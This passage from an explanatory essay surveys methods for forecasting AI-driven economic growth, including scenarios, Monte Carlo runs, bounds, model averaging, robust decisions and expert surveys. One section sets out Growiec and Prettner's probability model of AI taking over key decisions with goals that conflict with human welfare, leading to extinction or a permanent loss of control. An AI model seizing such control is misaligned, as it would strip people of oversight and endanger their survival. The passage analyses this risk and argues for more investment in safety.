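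In this framework, human thought limits growth. Once AI can do all essential thinking, programs can run on as many chips as the economy builds, and output grows in proportion to hardware. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect economic growth to approach the historical growth rate of computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. They assume that energy and other inputs stay plentiful, so their figure is no more reliable than other forecasts that leave out scarcity.

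Separating hardware from software doesn't show who receives the income. Growiec and colleagues add ownership in their survey of redistributive policies, and find that income kept by autonomous AI has the same effect on inequality among a country's people as income that goes to foreign owners. Economists already include foreign owners' profits in GDP but exclude them from national income. Suppose GDP is $100, with $10 going to people as wages and $90 to the owners of capital. If AI systems own 40% of the capital, they receive $36 and people receive $64. A forecast of human income would therefore need an estimate of the share of capital that AI systems own, which most growth models implicitly set to zero.

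Such work is hard to publish. Growiec, commenting on the LessWrong essay, agreed with most of it and complained that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups, while journals readily accept small changes to established models. If he is right, published models overrepresent the assumptions Kulveit criticizes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Growth with a chance of catastrophe

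In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a short account of the model, Growiec warns that its predictions about employment and the labor share hold only if AI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe first. Most growth models need the same warning. Growiec and Prettner include catastrophe directly, using four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), and that an AI with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control is

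p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

The table uses two of their illustrative sets of probabilities. In one, all four are 50%. In the other, transformative AI is certain, p₂ and p₃ are 30%, and p₄ is 50%.

| Outcome | All four at 50% | AI certain, takeover less likely |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% |
| Transformative AI, people keep control | 25% | 70% |
| AI takes over, good outcome | 6.25% | 10.5% |
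| AI takes over, catastrophe | 18.75% | 19.5% |

Two people could agree on the risk of catastrophe and disagree completely about growth. In this model, growth explodes only after a takeover, because slow human decisions otherwise limit it. The chance of explosive growth is then 25% or 30%, and most of those cases end in catastrophe. But the link between takeover and explosive growth is an assumption. If people set the goals and left the fast decisions to machines, growth could accelerate while people kept control.

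A growth model that tracks only output can fail to show human extinction. When AI serves people, capital grows by output minus human consumption and depreciation. If AI instead pursues some other good, such as the paperclips of a well-known thought experiment, paperclips replace human consumption in the equation. Output could follow the same path in both cases, even though everyone is dead in the second. Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that pursues most of what people need but leaves out something essential, such as fresh water or breathable air.

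They then ask how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. The answer depends on η, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer in the Euler equation. The next table applies their welfare formula to a gamble in which AI either causes extinction immediately or raises annual growth from 1.75% to 25% forever. Consumption starts at ten times the subsistence level, and people discount the future by 2% a year.

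| η | Largest risk of extinction worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 5% |

When η is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so faster growth soon adds little. At η = 2, even infinitely fast growth would justify an extinction risk of only about 5%. There is no such limit when η is 1 or less, and enough growth can outweigh almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behavior support, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They acknowledge that those studies measure how people spread their spending over time, which may be a poor guide to how humanity should weigh its own extinction.

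Trammell suggests on Epoch AI's podcast that new goods, such as pills that stop aging or devices that produce intense joy, could make extra consumption so attractive that people would accept more danger to get it sooner. In the formula, this would work like a lower η.

Ruan's literature review describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its developers don't bear all of them. If governments followed this policy, growth would at first be slower than the technology allowed. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do would therefore have to predict how much risk governments would accept.

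## Forecasting when no single model can be trusted

Governments, pension funds and companies have to plan for the next few decades before anyone knows which growth model is right. Economists have several ways to forecast without relying on a single estimate. Most of these methods account for imprecise estimates, but far fewer account for the possibility that the model's equations are wrong.

| Method | What the forecaster supplies | What comes out | Can it catch a wrong equation? |
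|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A few sets of inputs | One path for each set | Only if the scenarios use different equations |
| Parameter sampling | A range for each input | A spread of results | No |
| Bounds | Assumptions that can be defended | A range of possible answers | Yes, unless the equation is one of the assumptions |
| Priors from history | A list of past cases | A starting probability | Yes, but the answer depends on the list |
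| Model averaging | Several models, with weights | An average or a combined range | Only if a better model is on the list |
| Robust decisions | One model and a degree of distrust in it | An action | Partly |
| Expert judgment | Questions | Probabilities | Perhaps, but nobody can check for decades |

### Three paths to 2030

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios, by Korinek and colleagues, are an example of the first method. All three use the same equations, set σ across tasks at 0.5, and start in mid-2026, when AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it in 10% of the cases where it could help. They differ in how far AI advances by 2030 and how much it disrupts work.

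| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
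| Average wage in 2030, compared with no AI | 0.7% higher | 2.1% higher | 9.7% higher |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three inputs are each 2.5 to 3.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Because their effects multiply, the gain in GDP is 20 times as large. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that nobody can yet rule any of them out. The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because the model covers only cognitive work, and robots could transform physical work after that.

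The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the middle one is not necessarily the most likely. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers and how long those workers would need to find new jobs. When they ran the answers through the model, the median gain in GDP was 8.6%, close to the middle scenario. But the gains implied by the middle half of respondents ranged from 3% to 19%, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it. The survey is useful for comparing the public's expectations with economists' scenarios, but it adds no evidence about what AI will do.

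The three paths also leave out some of the model's uncertainty. Its wage results depend on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues did not measure this and assume in every scenario that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. If the economy can add any amount of capital at today's price, the wage is 30% higher.

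Combining inputs from different scenarios can produce worse outcomes for workers than any of the three scenarios. In one case, AI improves and spreads as in the substantial scenario, displaces workers as in the extreme one, and capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2% higher, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI would take 84% of the economy's gain.

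All these cases use the same equations, which leave out weak demand, financial crises, catastrophes and AI that speeds up its own development, so changing the inputs can't show what effects those would have. Scenarios cover structural error better when their equations differ too, as in Jones and Tonetti's three futures, which make different assumptions about the last few tasks.

### A thousand runs of one model

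A Monte Carlo simulation draws each of a model's uncertain inputs at random from a range, runs the model, and repeats the process many times. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) did this 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045. Each run compares two economies, one where AI only assists people and another where companies can copy AI agents that replace workers and researchers.

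The economy with agents grew faster than the other economy in about 98% of runs. Its annual growth rate was higher by 3.8 percentage points on average and 2.6 points at the median. By 2045 it was 3.6 times as large on average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be only 1.7 times as large, so a minority of runs with very fast growth account for much of the average.

Sytsma is unusually open about the evidence for each input, grading it from "well-established" to "pure speculation". The most important input is the number of AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. Its range spans a factor of a thousand, and Sytsma grades it "highly speculative". Another important input, the share of GDP spent on computing hardware, ranges from 0.3% to 10% on limited evidence. The spread of results therefore mostly reflects the ranges Sytsma chose for inputs that nobody has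 measured.

A forecaster also has to decide how likely each value within a range is. The number of AI workers per unit of computing power runs from 0.00001 to 0.01. If every value is equally likely, the median is about 0.005. If every tenfold step is equally likely, the median is about 0.0003, 16 times lower. Both choices are ways to represent ignorance about the same range, but they would lead to very different forecasts.

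More runs wouldn't reveal an error in the model's equations, because every run uses the same equations. Any AI agents in Sytsma's model are perfect substitutes for people. If people instead still had to do half of all work, measured by cost, and σ were 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI workers could at most double the economy's effective labor, or quadruple it if everyone could change jobs. None of the 1,000 runs could produce this result. Sytsma acknowledges that assuming perfect substitution may overstate growth, and that AI could change the income shares that the Cobb-Douglas formula holds constant.

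Sytsma does let one structural relationship change. The exponent that measures how hard ideas are to find can drift slightly as AI takes over research. Changing the size of this drift by 0.01 moves the growth gap by almost one percentage point, and by up to three near the edge of the range. Most growth models hold this exponent constant, which could hide the same sensitivity in their results.

### Bounds instead of estimates

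The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers get precise answers by making assumptions they can't defend. In what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. His alternative, partial identification, is to report every answer that fits the data and the assumptions a researcher is willing to defend.

Suppose 80% of firms answer a survey, and 30% of those say they use AI. Analysts usually assume that the missing firms are similar and report 30%. Without that assumption, all or none of the missing firms might use AI, so the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 44%. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range.

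The table applies the same approach to the weak-links formula, showing how much output rises if cognitive work becomes free and nobody changes jobs. The values of σ range from Gechert and colleagues' preferred estimate to the top of its confidence interval.

| Assumptions | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| σ is 0.5, and cognitive work is one-third of costs | 50% |
| σ is between 0.3 and 0.6, and cognitive work is one-third of costs | 19% to 84% |
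| σ is between 0.3 and 0.6, and cognitive work is one-third to one-half of costs | 19% to 183% |
| σ is below 1 | Any positive amount |

Every row still relies on the weak-links formula. If σ changes when prices fall by 99%, the true gain could be outside the first three ranges. A forecaster can drop the formula as well, but the resulting range may be too wide to use. Trammell and Korinek's algebra shows that past data are consistent with any positive wage after full automation, so the data alone give no useful bound.

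Bounds can be too wide for practical use, since a government can't base a budget on a forecast of "any positive number." They also don't show which values within a range are more likely. But they do show which assumption a conclusion depends on, and how much of the conclusion is left if a reader rejects that assumption.

### Probabilities from ignorance

Planners who need probabilities can start from the historical record without choosing a growth model. Davidson considers two ways of extending that record, and gives both some weight before considering any theory. In the "standard story", the steady growth of the past 150 years continues, while in the "explosive growth story", the acceleration of the past 10,000 years resumes. He favors the standard story for the near future because its data are more recent and more reliable. Over longer periods, he gives more weight to acceleration.

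He calls the resulting attitude the "ignorance story". Growth has increased greatly before, and without a deeper understanding of why, forecasters shouldn't rule out another increase. The argument is sound, but it doesn't give a numerical estimate.

One way to get a number is Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the eighteenth century. If a regime has lasted n years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it ends within the next m years is

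m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Steady American growth has lasted 156 years, counting from 1870. The rule gives a 6% chance that it ends within ten years and a 32% chance that it ends by 2100. It could end in a slowdown as well as an acceleration.

Counting large accelerations in growth gives a very different answer. There have been two in about 12,000 years, with the arrivals of farming and industry, which implies about a 1% chance of another by 2100. Measuring time by output growth instead of years would raise this estimate, because the economy now grows more in a few decades than it once did in millennia. These estimates don't rely on a growth equation that could be wrong, but the forecaster's choice of what to count can distort them in a similar way.

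### Averages that depend on the unlikely model

Another approach is to keep several models and give each a weight. Suppose a forecaster puts 80% weight on a model with 2% growth and 20% on a model with 15% growth. After ten years, output is 1.22 times today's level in the first model and 4.05 times in the second, so the average is

0.8 × 1.22 + 0.2 × 4.05 = 1.78

This equals growth of 6% a year, which neither model predicts. Averaging the two growth rates instead would give 4.6%. The gap between the average and the more likely model widens over time.

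| Years | Output in the more likely model | Average output | Growth implied by the average | Part of the average from the fast model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 6.0% | 45% |
| 30 | 1.8 times | 15 times | 9.4% | 90% |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 219 times | 11.4% | 99% |

After 50 years, the average comes almost entirely from the model that the forecaster considers unlikely. Halving that model's weight to 10% would roughly halve the average. A reader therefore learns more from the two outcomes and their weights than from the average.

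Economists often base the weights on how well each model fits past data. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (how well model 1 predicted the data ÷ how well model 2 did)

If two models are observationally equivalent, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds never change, so past data can't replace the forecaster's judgment. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the models share, such as leaving out land.

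The economist Martin Weitzman warned more generally, in a 2009 paper on climate change, that unlikely extremes can dominate an average. Suppose output has a 10% chance of rising tenfold, a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, a 0.1% chance of rising a thousandfold, and so on. Each possibility adds the same amount to the average, so the average depends mainly on how many possibilities the forecaster includes.

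Weitzman was worried about losses. If η is 2 in the Euler equation, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its normal level. A 1% chance of such a collapse then matters as much to a saver as normal times do. He also showed that forecasters who are uncertain about the model should consider extremes more likely than a single model implies, because they have to estimate variability from limited data. In his strongest result, the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus objected that this requires special assumptions about preferences and the probabilities of extreme events, but the milder warning about unlikely, severe losses doesn't depend on them.

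By contrast, a high η makes booms count for less. In the 80–20 example, average output after 30 years is 15 times today's, but with η at 2, people would value the gamble only as much as a guaranteed output of 2.2 times today's. An unlikely boom can therefore account for most of a forecast of average GDP while having little effect on what a cautious government should do.

### Choosing a policy without trusting the model

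Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a method for making decisions with a model that may be wrong. They borrowed it from engineers, who design control systems to keep working when the equations behind them are slightly off. A planner begins with one model and its probabilities, then imagines an opponent who can distort the probabilities to make a policy look bad. Larger distortions cost the opponent more. In a simple case, the planner gives each policy the score

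θ · log(average of e^(loss/θ))

and picks the lowest. The number θ measures trust in the model. When θ is very large, the score is the average loss, and as θ approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible loss.

Suppose a government is deciding how much to set aside for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Its model gives an 80% chance of little automation, 15% of partial automation and 5% of full automation. The losses in the table are illustrative percentages of GDP.

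| Fund | Loss with little automation | Loss with partial automation | Loss with full automation | Average loss | Score at θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 20 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Small | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Large | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A small fund is best whether or not the government trusts its model, so the government can act without settling which forecast is right. Having no fund is better than having a large one on average, but worse for a government that doubts its probabilities. But a government that cared only about the worst case would choose the large fund.

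The method allows for some structural error, because the opponent can put more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under the model. But the opponent does this by multiplying the model's probabilities, so if full automation has zero probability in the model, it stays at zero. The method can therefore guard only against possibilities the planner has thought to include.

Sytsma's study has a similar gap. Sytsma calculates that to make up for slower growth until 2045, the safety benefits of purely assistive AI would have to be worth 2.8 years of today's GDP to a planner with little aversion to risk, and 1.2 years to a very cautious one, who cares less about unlikely booms. But agents are safe in every run, so the cautious planner compares only different degrees of prosperity. Including even a few runs in which AI does serious harm could lower both figures considerably.

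### What the experts expect

Experts can consider factors that no model includes. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. They range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year (Acemoglu) to 30 points (Epoch AI's GATE simulation). According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

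People in the AI industry often forecast growth near the upper end of the range. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner raises the possibility of 30% or more in an essay. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

The entries in Cunningham's list are a mix of people's expectations and the results of "what if" calculations. Ege Erdil, the lead author of *GATE*, says he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18% depends on full automation within 20 years.

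The low forecasts are also less independent than they look, and several institutions may agree because they started from the same number. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's method, and the IMF and Penn Wharton forecasts also use 23% as the share of tasks where AI is profitable. The Bank for International Settlements based its assumed productivity gain partly on the Goldman Sachs forecast, which is also on the list.

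Surveys can collect beliefs directly, but the answers depend on the questions. Davidson describes an earlier survey in which experts' average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Every expert was at least 90% sure that growth would average less than 5%. But the experts were shown growth data only for 1900 to 2000 and weren't asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. On a bell curve fitted to their answers, 30% growth is 25 standard deviations above the mean, which rules it out for practical purposes. That near-certainty comes from the shape of the curve, since the experts weren't asked about explosive growth.

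For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. All respondents forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability.

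The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. AI experts expected 3.0% and 5.3%. Growing at 3.5% instead of 2% for 20 years would leave output about a third higher. That is plausible if some essential tasks still need people, but much less so if machines can do all production work for far less than people cost. The economists pointed to slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of energy and chips, but these are more convincing as reasons for a delay than as reasons for growth to stay this low for 20 years.

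The economists were also unsure. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, were 1% and 7%. When Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's probabilities to show the full range of views, they grouped all growth above 10% together, so 12% and 30% look the same in their charts. They note that the pooled probabilities can be inaccurate even when each person's are accurate. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey. It closed months before METR reported that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the same people might now consider the rapid scenario more likely.

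### Why the forecasts differ

Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this and found the opposite. A rough calculation with their economists' forecasts for 2025 to 2029 shows why. It starts from typical answers, then moves one set of beliefs from roughly the lower to the upper quartile.

| Belief that changes | Growth with the lower answers | Growth with the higher answers | Difference |
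|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.3 points |
| What AI progress does to growth | 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.9 points |

For the next few years, the evidence favors Karger and colleagues. Their result is less convincing for 2050, because the scenarios describe what AI can do only in 2030. Two economists who accept the same scenario could still expect very different AI by 2050, and that difference would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics. Cunningham was also explaining a different set of forecasts. Acemoglu's calculation applies AI to 4.6% of GDP, while in GATE, AI eventually automates everything, so assumptions about AI explain much of the gap between their forecasts.

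Coey's explanation fits the survey better. He argues that economists treat weak links as serious limits on growth, while AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years. An August 2026 article in Asterisk attributed the disagreement to different starting beliefs. Karger and colleagues found some support for that view in the economists' written reasons, which relied more on historical growth rates and past technologies than on the details of each AI scenario.

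Forecasters who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the conclusion because they started with different beliefs. Suppose one forecaster begins with a 2% chance of explosive growth and another with 30%. Both then learn something that is five times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should raise their estimate to 9% and the second to 68%. For the first forecaster to reach 68%, the evidence would have to be about 100 times as likely if explosive growth is coming.

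AI Frontiers traces the differences between forecasts to three assumptions that economists can already test. If forecasters disagree mainly because they started with different beliefs, most test results will narrow the disagreement only slowly. The most useful tests have a possible result that one side considers almost impossible. Machines building more machines with almost no human labor would be such a result, but a year of 3% growth would not.
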